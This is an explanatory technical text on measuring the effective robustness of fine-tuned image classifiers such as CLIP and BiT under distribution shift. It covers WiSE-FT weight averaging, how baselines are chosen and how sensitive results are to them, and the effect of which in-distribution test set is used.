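Andreassen and colleagues tracked ρ epoch by epoch during fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of ResNet classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k, or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They also used six other networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10, with its replication CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set, or on ImageNet, with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R as the shifted test sets.

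For ImageNetV2 they took the published results of Recht and colleagues, added a few weak classifiers to cover low accuracies, and fitted this baseline on the logit scale:

β(x) = expit(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896)

The pretrained models' ρ followed a similar pattern in every setting. It started near zero, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. Networks trained from random initial weights had no significant ρ at any point. Changing the learning rate or the loss function made little difference.

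Training the whole network rather than only its last layer also made little difference. For the pretrained BiT models, only the last layer was trained, so the encoder that produced the high ρ was still intact when ρ declined. Damage to the pretrained features therefore can't fully explain the decline.

How much ρ remains after fine-tuning depends on the shift. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one large BiT model on ImageNet and tested it on all three shifted sets. By the end of fine-tuning, ρ had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They could not explain the difference, but noted that Taori and colleagues had found the same one among fully trained models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports a partial loss on the ImageNet shifts, where fine-tuned CLIP models had lower ρ than zero-shot ones, though it was still significant.

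### How much of the peak comes from the definition

ρ rises and falls partly because of how the score is defined. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift has a ρ of x − β(x), the gap between its ID accuracy and the baseline's prediction. With the ImageNetV2 baseline above, that gap is 2.5 points at 10% ID accuracy, 13.0 points at 65% and 7.7 points at 90%, so ρ would peak in the middle of training even for this ideal model.

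Andreassen and colleagues therefore also plotted ρ as a share of the gap. This share mostly declined throughout fine-tuning, so the late loss of robustness is real, but the early rise in ρ is not good evidence that the model was becoming more robust.

A "mixed classifier" can have positive effective robustness (ρ) even though it combines two models that have none. Suppose a program flips a coin for each image. On heads it uses an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.8% on ImageNetV2, and on tails it guesses at random among the 1,000 classes. Its accuracies are about 40% and 34.4%. The baseline predicts only 29.7% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 40% accuracy on ImageNet, so the program has a ρ of +4.7 percentage points, nearly as much as zero-shot CLIP. This happens because the mixture's accuracies fall on the straight line between those of the two models, and the baseline curves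 below that line when plotted in percentages.

Such a classifier shows that a ρ of 5 points is a much smaller achievement at 40% accuracy than at 85%. Nobody would use it, and Andreassen and colleagues point out that this construction can't give both high ρ and high ID accuracy.

### Pretraining data and model size

To study how the amount of pretraining data affects effective robustness (ρ), Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned BiT models on CIFAR-10 after pretraining them on random subsets of JFT. They recorded the highest ρ each model reached on CIFAR-10.1. This peak rose with subset size up to 32 million images, then levelled off. All the models had the same number of pretraining steps, and the researchers suspect that this limit caused the plateau.

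Models pretrained on JFT generally reached higher peaks than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which in turn peaked higher than those pretrained on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet between ImageNet-21k pretraining and CIFAR-10 fine-tuning lowered the peak by about 1 point. Larger networks also peaked higher. The smallest BiT model was an exception to both patterns, since its ImageNet version peaked higher than its JFT version and higher than larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues had not done the pretraining themselves and could not tell why.

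These results all concern peak robustness, which occurs while the model is still well short of its final accuracy. A higher peak does not necessarily mean more robustness at the end of fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested models after fine-tuning on a set of related tasks in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, and concluded that large pretraining datasets do not always guarantee robustness at that stage.

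### What robust models get right

Mania and Sra argue that a model far above the line either gets images right that stronger models get wrong or benefits from a favourable shift. Andreassen and colleagues checked both explanations for ImageNetV2 and found evidence for the first. They measured dominance probability, which is how often the weaker model in a pair is right where the stronger one is wrong. At its peak ρ, a BiT model pretrained on JFT had higher dominance probabilities than any pair of standard models. They found no sign that the shift affected its predictions unusually.

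The researchers then collected the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every standard model had misclassified. A BiT model pretrained on JFT classified 237 of them correctly, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they looked through them.

Fine-tuning made both models' predictions more like those of standard classifiers. However, CLIP with a fine-tuned last layer still made unusually different predictions, even though its ρ on ImageNetV2 was about zero. Making different errors from other models is therefore not enough to raise ρ.

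### Failed attempts to keep the score high

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into fine-tuning, would preserve effective robustness (ρ) by reducing forgetting. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. With replay, accuracy was still 63% at the end, but ρ on CIFAR-10.1 declined just as it did without replay. Using 10 or 100 times as many ImageNet batches as CIFAR-10 batches did not help either.

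Another possible cause was the new last layer, which starts from random weights. Matching the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes let fine-tuning begin from the pretrained last layer, but this brought no improvement, with or without replay. A weak penalty for moving the last layer away from its pretrained weights did not improve ρ, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high ID accuracy.

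The choice of training images had more effect. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness (ρ) than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy. Gradually removing the easy images during training left ρ unchanged. Further training an already accurate model on hard images raised ρ but lowered its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. None of the methods tested combined high ρ with high ID accuracy.

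### WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues came closer by changing what happens after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", has three steps:

1. Take the zero-shot model and call its weights θ₀. They include the image encoder and the last layer made from the caption vectors.
2. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and call the new weights θ₁.
3. Average the two sets of weights, one number at a time:

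θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the zero-shot model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the data the model will be used on.

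When fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their class scores. Both models use the same encoder g, and the scores g(x)ᵀW are linear in W.

It is harder to explain why averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works when fine-tuning has changed every weight, because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces one no better than an untrained network. But Wortsman and colleagues found that when the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They relate this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but leave the exact reason open.

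The averaged model is also much more accurate than choosing at random between the two original models. For the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, choosing at random would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on average across the five shifts, halfway between the two models. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 reaches 86.8% and 76.9%, so its gains go well beyond those from the kind of mixing that produced an artificial ρ above.

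Part of the explanation seems to be that the two models make different mistakes and are confident on different data. Wortsman and colleagues examined this for the version that trains only the last layer, measuring confidence as the difference between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift. When their scores are averaged, the more confident model has more influence. On most of the shifted sets, the averaged prediction matched the zero-shot model's in most cases where the two models disagreed. ImageNetV2 was the exception, as one might expect, because it was built to resemble ImageNet.

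The main results for the larger CLIP model are below, in percent. The predictions and ρ values come from applying Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNetV2 baseline to the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues report.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 | 73.4 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.8 | 75.5 | +0.3 | 72.6 |
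| Standard fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, last layer only, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 | +2.8 | 75.9 |
| WiSE-FT, all weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 | 76.9 |

The version of WiSE-FT that averages all the weights has the highest value in every accuracy column. It beats standard fine-tuning by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by an average of 8.3 points under distribution shift. The largest gain is on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises from 65.4% to 79.9%.

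The ρ column ranks the models differently. Zero-shot CLIP comes first by a wide margin, although its ImageNetV2 accuracy is the lowest of the five. Averaging only the last layer scores higher than averaging everything, despite being 3.1 points worse on ImageNet and 3.2 points worse on ImageNetV2. An ordinary model that lost 3.1 points on ImageNet would be expected to lose 4.2 on ImageNetV2, so losing only 3.2 gives last-layer averaging the higher ρ.

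Scores for models above 83% ImageNet accuracy are somewhat uncertain because the testbed has no models there, so the baseline is extrapolated. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to plain percentages gives ρ = +1.3 instead of −0.1 for standard fine-tuning, and +3.4 instead of +1.8 for the fully averaged WiSE-FT model. Both baselines give the zero-shot model about the same score, and both rank WiSE-FT between it and standard fine-tuning.

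WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, since otherwise there is no complete θ₀ to average with the fine-tuned weights. In the published version of their paper, Andreassen and colleagues acknowledged that WiSE-FT achieved high ρ at high accuracy, which they had been unable to do, but described it as limited to CLIP-style models. Wortsman and colleagues did, however, apply it to a classifier pretrained on JFT by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand. With α = 0.8, the averaged model scored 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model under shift and stayed within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

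### The difference in ρ between two models

Most claims about robust fine-tuning compare two models, so it helps to have a formula for the difference between their scores. Write ID(f) and OOD(f) for the two accuracies of a model f. If f and g share the same test sets and the same baseline, subtracting the definition of ρ(g) from that of ρ(f) gives

ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [OOD(f) − OOD(g)] − [β(ID(f)) − β(ID(g))]

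The first bracket is the difference in OOD accuracy, which is the relative robustness τ if g is the reference model for f. The second is the difference the baseline predicts from ID accuracy alone. If the two models have the same ID accuracy, the second bracket is zero, so the difference in ρ equals the difference in OOD accuracy for any baseline.

When ID accuracies differ, what matters is how steeply the baseline rises between them. If s is its average slope over that range, the formula becomes

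ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [OOD(f) − OOD(g)] − s · [ID(f) − ID(g)]

The difference in effective robustness (ρ) between two models does not depend on the height of the baseline. Two researchers could disagree by 10 points about each model's ρ and still agree about the difference, provided that their baselines rise by the same amount between the two models' ID accuracies.

The fully averaged WiSE-FT model outperforms standard fine-tuning by 8.3 points OOD and 0.6 points ID. If the baseline for the average of the five shifts has a slope of 1, WiSE-FT's advantage in ρ is 8.3 − 0.6 = 7.7 points. With a slope of 2, it is 7.1 points. The slope would have to be almost 14 to cancel the gain, which is implausible for this average. The conclusion that WiSE-FT is more robust than standard fine-tuning therefore hardly depends on the baseline.

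WiSE-FT's OOD accuracy is 3.5 points higher than the zero-shot model's, and its ImageNet accuracy is 10.2 points higher. If the baseline rises by more than 3.5 points over that range, WiSE-FT has lower effective robustness (ρ) than the zero-shot model. This happens with any slope above about 0.34. With a slope of 1, WiSE-FT's ρ is 6.7 points lower.

A slope above 0.34 is very likely. WiSE-FT beats the zero-shot model by 9.0 points on ImageNetV2, 3.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 2.2 on ImageNet-A, 2.0 on ObjectNet and 0.4 on ImageNet-R, or 17.4 in total. The ImageNetV2 baseline rises by 13.0 points between the two models' ImageNet accuracies, so average ρ falls if the other four baselines rise by more than 4.4 points in total. The ImageNet-A baseline could rise that much on its own, since it climbs at least 8 points for each point of ID accuracy in this range.

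More than half of the total gain comes from ImageNetV2, the shift most like ImageNet and the one where better ImageNet accuracy helps most predictably. Even there, the 9.0-point gain is 4.0 points smaller than the baseline predicts.

### What it means to "preserve robustness"

WiSE-FT is more accurate than the zero-shot model both in distribution and under distribution shift, but it has lower effective robustness. Whether it "preserves robustness" depends on whether robustness means accuracy under distribution shift or effective robustness.

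WiSE-FT is at least as accurate as the zero-shot model on average over the five ImageNet shifts, but it is less accurate on some individual test sets. On YTBB-Robust, a video test set, Wortsman and colleagues report 95.8% for zero-shot CLIP, 66.5% after fine-tuning the last layer and 89.7% for WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. WiSE-FT therefore recovers most of the loss but remains 6.1 points below the zero-shot model. *The Geometry of Robustness*, which uses WiSE-FT as a comparison method for the smaller ViT-B/16, reports 75.1% for WiSE-FT on ImageNet-R, against 77.6% for the zero-shot model, and 47.6% on ImageNet-A, against 50.1%. WiSE-FT's average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R is still 4.0 points above the zero-shot model's, because it gains a lot on ImageNetV2 and somewhat less on ImageNet-Sketch. These figures vary with the learning rate and α.

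In a weaker sense, ρ only has to stay above zero, which is how Wortsman and colleagues define a robust model. WiSE-FT meets this condition on ImageNetV2, while standard fine-tuning ends up at about zero. On the five-shift average, WiSE-FT also has the positive τ that Taori and colleagues require, measured against either the fine-tuned or the zero-shot model. But a model's ρ could stay above zero even after the model lost nearly all of its original advantage.

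The strictest meaning is that ρ should be no lower than before fine-tuning. WiSE-FT fails this on ImageNetV2, where ρ drops from 5.8 to 1.8, and almost certainly on the five-shift average too. There is less room for ρ to be large at high accuracy, but this explains only a small part of the drop. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would have ρ = 11.9 at the zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy and 9.1 at WiSE-FT's. Zero-shot CLIP reaches about half of the no-loss value at its accuracy, and WiSE-FT reaches about a fifth.

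Treating the strict meaning as the goal would still be a mistake. On ImageNetV2, ρ is highest at α = 0, so someone choosing α by this score alone would not fine-tune and would give up 10.2 points on ImageNet and 9.0 on ImageNetV2. For most uses, the averaged model is clearly better.

Anyone claiming that a method preserves robustness should therefore name the reference model and report ID and OOD accuracy along with ρ. The claim that WiSE-FT is more robust than standard fine-tuning is well supported on these shifts. WiSE-FT also at least matches the zero-shot model in average OOD accuracy, but its effective robustness is lower, at least when ImageNet is the only ID test set. Later work has rescored WiSE-FT using two ID test sets.

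## Choosing the models that define the baseline

The scores for WiSE-FT and standard fine-tuning came from a line fitted to classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Fitting the line to other models can change ρ for the same accuracies, and can change which of two methods scores higher. Anyone scoring fine-tuned models therefore has to decide whether to include pretrained models in the testbed, and this decision matters more on some datasets than on others.

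### Where pretrained models fall

Miller and colleagues trained some networks from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the task's own images. They took other networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the same images.

On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, but the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch. On these datasets, ρ is therefore about the same whichever group the line is fitted to.

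iWildCam was different. The task is to name the animal, if there is one, in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. The training photos come from 243 cameras and the OOD photos from 48 others, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Here the fine-tuned networks followed their own line, with higher OOD scores for the same ID score and a much closer fit (R² of 0.881, against 0.536 for networks trained from scratch). A from-scratch baseline on iWildCam is therefore both lower and much less certain. Some of the scatter is probably measurement error. The scores are macro F1, an average in which every species counts equally, and many species have ten or fewer test images.

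A training setting also shifted the line. Fine-tuned iWildCam models that used weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lay above the line of those that did not. The models with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay, so this does not show that adding it makes a model better. But because of the shift, two researchers could both fit a line to "ordinarily fine-tuned" networks and get different baselines.

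Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet's varied photographs may help a network recognise things from viewpoints that none of the training cameras had. This would help less on FMoW, because satellite images are all taken from directly above. They did not test this idea.

Models with no fine-tuning formed another line. Miller and colleagues ran ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 images without further training, matching the classes by hand (ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, for example, while CIFAR-10 just has "dog"). The results lay closer to y = x, the line on which accuracy is the same on both test sets, but still below it. Because these classifiers were not trained on CIFAR-10, the remaining drop suggests that the CIFAR-10.2 images are somewhat harder for current models. The rest of the usual drop would then come from training on CIFAR-10. Zero-shot CLIP was slightly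 above the from-scratch line and below the zero-shot ImageNet classifiers.

More pretraining data doesn't always put a model above the line either. CLIP with a newly trained last layer was above it on CIFAR-10 but not noticeably so on FMoW, perhaps because the web has many more pictures of cats and trucks than satellite images of land use.

A simulation by Miller and colleagues may help explain why there are several lines. Using their two-class mathematical model, they added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. The extra examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and each amount produced its own roughly straight line. If real pretraining works similarly, each kind and amount of pretraining data has its own line. Shi and colleagues likewise needed separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection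 of captioned Flickr photos.

### What each baseline measures

Suppose a method fine-tunes a pretrained checkpoint, meaning one particular set of saved weights, and produces a model f. Write β_S for a baseline fitted to models trained from scratch and β_F for one fitted to models fine-tuned in the ordinary way from the same checkpoint. If x is the ID accuracy of f, its score against the from-scratch baseline splits into two parts:

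acc_OOD(f) − β_S(x) = [acc_OOD(f) − β_F(x)] + [β_F(x) − β_S(x)]

The first bracket is the score of f against the same-checkpoint baseline, which measures what the method adds to ordinary fine-tuning. The second is the gap between the two lines, which measures what pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning gives without the method. The score against a from-scratch baseline is the sum of the two, so a method that adds nothing to ordinary fine-tuning can still get a high ρ if it starts from a good checkpoint.

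That sum is the right quantity for someone choosing a model to deploy, who wants to know whether the finished model is more robust than one trained on the task's data alone and has little reason to care which stage of training made it so. The from-scratch baseline also suits the study of pretraining itself. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses it for this and finds that various pretrained models have very little effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while some have a substantial amount on ImageNet-Sketch. The baseline is also practical, since the same line can be used for every checkpoint and many classifiers trained only on ImageNet are already public.

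The same-checkpoint baseline is the better choice for evaluating a fine-tuning method, because the claim is that the method beats ordinary fine-tuning. A baseline can also consist of models that share a kind of pretraining but need not share a checkpoint. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) uses Miller and colleagues' line for ImageNet-pretrained iWildCam models and measures how far models with altered pretraining data lie from it. A positive score relative to this line means more robustness than ImageNet pretraining usually gives, which is a harder standard than the from-scratch line.

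A same-checkpoint baseline requires many fine-tuning runs that cover a range of ID accuracies. Researchers must also decide what counts as ordinary fine-tuning, which is difficult because settings such as weight decay and the learning rate can change OOD accuracy at nearly the same ID accuracy.

The standard also varies between checkpoints. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) plots accuracy on the fine-tuning data against average accuracy on seven OOD datasets for several methods. With ImageNet-pretrained models, ordinary fine-tuning gave one of the best trade-offs between the two. With CLIP models, linear probing and weight averaging were among the best instead. Beating ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems easier from a CLIP checkpoint, and a ρ of +3 against one checkpoint's baseline is not equivalent to +3 against another's.

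Finally, there may be no line to fit. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks across nine architectures and compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. Some pairs had a clear rising trend. In others, networks with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every network failed on the OOD data, or the points showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling trend, whereas Teney and colleagues, who looked within single networks, did. A clear trend among ImageNet classifiers therefore doesn't guarantee one among models fine-tuned on another task.

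### Two methods, two baselines

The choice of baseline models can change how two methods compare, as an invented example shows. Method A produces a model with 75% ID and 62% OOD accuracy, and method B produces one with 85% and 76%. Baseline 1 is the line from the earlier worked example, with w = 1 and b = −0.7, and baseline 2 has w = 1.2 and b = −0.92.

| | ID | OOD | Predicted by baseline 1 | ρ | Predicted by baseline 2 | ρ |
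|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 75.0 | 62.0 | 59.8 | +2.2 | 59.8 | +2.2 |
| Method B | 85.0 | 76.0 | 73.8 | +2.2 | 76.2 | −0.2 |

Methods A and B have the same effective robustness under baseline 1. Under baseline 2, method A keeps its score but method B has no effective robustness, although neither model has changed. Both baselines predict the same out-of-distribution accuracy at 75% in-distribution accuracy, but baseline 2 is steeper, so its prediction is 2.4 points higher at 85%.

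If baseline 1 comes from models trained from scratch and baseline 2 from ordinary fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, both columns are correct. Method B's model is 2.2 points better than a from-scratch model of equal ID accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning would have done slightly better. Only Method A's model improves on ordinary fine-tuning.

Raising the baseline without tilting it, with w = 1 and b = −0.5, gives predictions of 64.5% and 77.5%, so method A scores −2.5 and method B −1.5. Both methods now appear to reduce robustness, but their scores differ by only about one point. The ranking depends on the baseline's steepness, not its height, as the formula for differences in ρ implies. But a claim of "positive effective robustness" depends heavily on the height, and so on whether the testbed includes pretrained models.

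### A benchmark with few training examples

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) asked whether robust fine-tuning still works with only thousands of labelled images. They used 1, 5 or about 13 images per class from ImageNet, subsets of similar total size from iWildCam and Camelyon17, and the full training sets.

Singh and colleagues used a baseline that lies between the two kinds described so far. Their standard models are networks pretrained on ImageNet, most of them without labels. They trained these on each full dataset and on subsets of several sizes, then fitted one line per dataset to all the results. They left CLIP out of the fit because it is unclear which data are in distribution for it, and instead treated starting from CLIP as an intervention.

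| Dataset | Slope w | Intercept b | R² | Mean absolute error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mean of five shifts | 0.825 | −1.609 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| iWildCam | 0.850 | −0.496 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.325 | 0.665 | 0.50 | 3.44 |

With this baseline, every score for a CLIP-based method includes the benefit of CLIP's pretraining. The effect is easiest to see with one ImageNet image per class. Zero-shot CLIP, with no fine-tuning, has a ρ of +30.3, and its OOD accuracy is only half a point lower than that of WiSE-FT applied to CLIP. WiSE-FT's ρ of +29.9 is therefore not evidence that the method itself adds robustness.

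WiSE-FT still deserves some credit for keeping robustness that another method, LP-FT, lost. LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network, has a ρ of only +13.9 when applied to CLIP with the same images. But WiSE-FT didn't create any robustness, and readers can't tell from its ρ of +29.9 alone whether it kept robustness or created it.

With the full ImageNet training set, WiSE-FT scores +22.2 and LP-FT scores +19.6. The 2.6-point gap is the same in raw OOD accuracy, so the two models have equal ID accuracy and no choice of baseline would change the gap. Both methods share the other 19.6 points, which depend on leaving CLIP out of the fit.

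The table below gives ρ after training on the full datasets. MSN is one of the ImageNet-pretrained networks, and Model Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned models.

| Starting model | Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | LP-FT | +5.16 | −1.41 | −0.45 |
| MSN | WiSE-FT | +6.66 | −3.84 | +6.22 |
| MSN | Model Soups | +0.53 | −0.93 | −0.35 |
| CLIP | LP-FT | +19.60 | −3.60 | +0.37 |
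| CLIP | WiSE-FT | +22.24 | +3.98 | +2.85 |
| CLIP | Model Soups | +11.00 | +3.20 | +5.93 |

The ranking of the three methods varies by dataset. Starting from MSN, WiSE-FT scores highest on ImageNet and Camelyon17 and lowest on iWildCam. Starting from CLIP, it scores highest on ImageNet and iWildCam but below Model Soups on Camelyon17. The ImageNet scores for CLIP use accuracies from earlier papers, and the Model Soups score among them is for a different architecture, so they are only roughly comparable. Changing the checkpoint can matter as much as changing the method. When Singh and colleagues replaced MSN with DINO, another ImageNet-pretrained network, WiSE-FT's ρ on iWildCam rose from −3.84 to +1.85.

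They conclude that only the combination of WiSE-FT and CLIP significantly improves robustness across all three datasets and the different amounts of data. They count an improvement as significant if the model has a positive τ and lies above the line by more than one standard deviation of the standard models' scatter, measured in logits.

This conclusion needs a caveat for Camelyon17, where the successful model listed as WiSE-FT is CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues tried α = 0, 0.5 and 1 and kept the value with the best ID accuracy, which was 1, the fine-tuned model alone. Averaging in the zero-shot weights does harm because zero-shot CLIP is close to guessing on tissue images, with 50.5% ID accuracy on two classes. With the full training set, OOD accuracy is 94.3% at α = 1 and 70.6% at α = 0.5.

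The Camelyon17 line is also a weak basis for any ranking, with an R² of 0.50. Singh and colleagues advise giving priority to τ there because it needs no line. However, they calculate τ for the CLIP-based methods relative to MSN, so it also combines the effect of the method with the change of checkpoint. Calculating τ relative to ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP would avoid this problem.

### Beyond the accuracies of the testbed

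A baseline is also less reliable outside the range of ID accuracies in its testbed, and strong fine-tuned models are often above that range. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, PNASNet-5-Large, one of the most accurate standard models, reaches 82.7% on ImageNet, while fine-tuned versions of the larger CLIP model reach 86 to 87%. On the logit scale, going from 82.7% to 86.2% is about as far as going from 78.5% to 82.7%, so the extrapolation is not extreme, but there is no standard model at the higher accuracy to check the prediction against.

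Part of the resulting error can be calculated. If z is a model's ID accuracy in logits, and z̄ is the average over the n models in the fit, the standard error of the line at z is

s · √(1/n + (z − z̄)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter of the models around the line. The error grows with distance from the middle of the testbed, and it grows faster if the testbed covers a narrow range. The formula assumes that the trend stays straight, though, and for fine-tuned models a bend is probably the greater danger.

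The bend in the ImageNet-A trend shows how badly the choice of models can distort the baseline. A researcher with only models weaker than a ResNet-50 would have fitted a nearly flat line, and every later network would then have appeared extremely robust.

Milder failures are harder to recognise. Miller and colleagues fitted lines to standard networks and extended them down to much weaker classifiers, such as random forests and nearest neighbours. The predictions were fairly good on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and one video test set, but poorer on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the other video set. Two of the most accurate models in their CIFAR-10 testbed, both trained with extra unlabelled images, lay below the line on CIFAR-10.2 and above it on CIFAR-10.1. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data caused this or the trend stops being straight at such high accuracies.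 The same doubt applies to a fine-tuned CLIP model that lies a point or two off an extrapolated line.

Even when a line isn't strictly extrapolated, its upper end can depend on very few models. In the ImageNet fit of Singh and colleagues, only two of the standard models used the full training set, and the rest used at most about 13 images per class. The line appears to be too low at that end. LP-FT applied to MSN has a ρ of +5.2, yet its OOD accuracy is 0.6 points below that of the MSN reference model. Calculating from the fitted line gives the LP-FT model an ID accuracy of about 81.7%, while the reference would need 85.6% to lie on the line. Unless the reference is that accurate, it has a positive ρ despite being a standard model, and part of LP-FT's +5.2 is an error in the baseline.

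Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have ID accuracies close to that of the model being scored, which is another reason to use them as the baseline. Adding weaker models by stopping fine-tuning early would make the baseline line too shallow. Andreassen and colleagues found that ρ is higher partway through fine-tuning than at the end, so these models would raise the lower part of the line.

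If only an extrapolated baseline is available, the difference in effective robustness between two models with similar ID accuracy is more reliable than either model's score, because an error in the baseline affects both scores about equally and largely cancels. WiSE-FT can be compared with standard fine-tuning this way, but not with zero-shot CLIP, whose ID accuracy is much lower.

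## Choosing the in-distribution test set

The baselines for ImageNet shifts all predict OOD accuracy from accuracy on the ImageNet test set. For a model pretrained on web images, a test set of web images is an equally reasonable ID set. Shi and colleagues found that switching from one to the other can reverse which models appear more robust.

### The reversal

One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. When it was plotted against accuracy on a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models' line was mostly the higher one. The models and their ImageNetV2 accuracies were the same in both plots.

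The choice of ID test set also reversed the ranking of models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models were more accurate than CIFAR-10 models with equal CIFAR-10 accuracy, but less accurate than CIFAR-10 models with equal ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-R, using YFCC as the ID test set eliminated the YFCC models' advantage over the ImageNet models but did not put the ImageNet models ahead.

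An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose two models both score 50% on the shifted data.

| Model trained on | ImageNet accuracy | YFCC accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62 | 45 | 50 |
| YFCC | 55 | 55 | 50 |

Both models reach 50% OOD accuracy, but which one has the higher ρ depends on the ID set. Each model does relatively badly on data unlike its training data, so the YFCC model has the lower ID accuracy when ImageNet is the ID set. Any baseline that rises with ID accuracy then predicts a lower OOD accuracy for the YFCC model, which gives it the higher ρ. If YFCC is the ID set, the ImageNet model gets the higher ρ for the same reason.

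Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, measured how large this mismatch can be. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million web images with their text. They searched it for ImageNet's classes using the text alone, which gave them 822,000 images in 915 classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet's own test set. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two, so the new images do not seem to be harder in general. (CLIP may have had some advantage, because Shirali and Hardt used its text encoder to select the images.)

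They trace the difference to how people chose the images. ImageNet's annotators looked at each image before accepting it, and the accepted images within a class resemble one another. Selecting images by caption produces more variety, and the ImageNet classifiers did worst in the classes where the new images were more varied than ImageNet's. A model trained on ImageNet therefore has an advantage on the ImageNet test set that a web-trained model lacks.

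### Predicting from two ID test sets

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to use both ID test sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the new baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and the multi-ID effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Least squares finds w_x, w_y and b, as it does for the single-ID baseline. On the logit scale, the two-ID baseline is a plane instead of a line. If w_y is zero, the formula reduces to the single-ID formula.

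Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. If each model in the testbed had nearly the same accuracy on both sets, the regression could not separate their contributions to predicted OOD accuracy, and w_x and w_y would be unstable. Shi and colleagues therefore trained models on each full dataset, on subsets containing 5% to 50% of it, and on mixtures of the two. Models trained on mixtures made up more than half of each testbed for the ImageNet shifts. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, leaving these models out of the fit raised the average error in predicting their ObjectNet accuracy from 1.47 to 2.91 points.

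ImageNet comes with a labelled test set, but YFCC and LAION have only images and text. Shi and colleagues labelled these images by searching for ImageNet class names in YFCC's tags and LAION's full text. They kept an image only if it matched exactly one class. From each class with at least 100 such images, they moved 50 from the training data to the test set. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. They scored models only on classes shared by all the test sets in a comparison, to keep the accuracies comparable.

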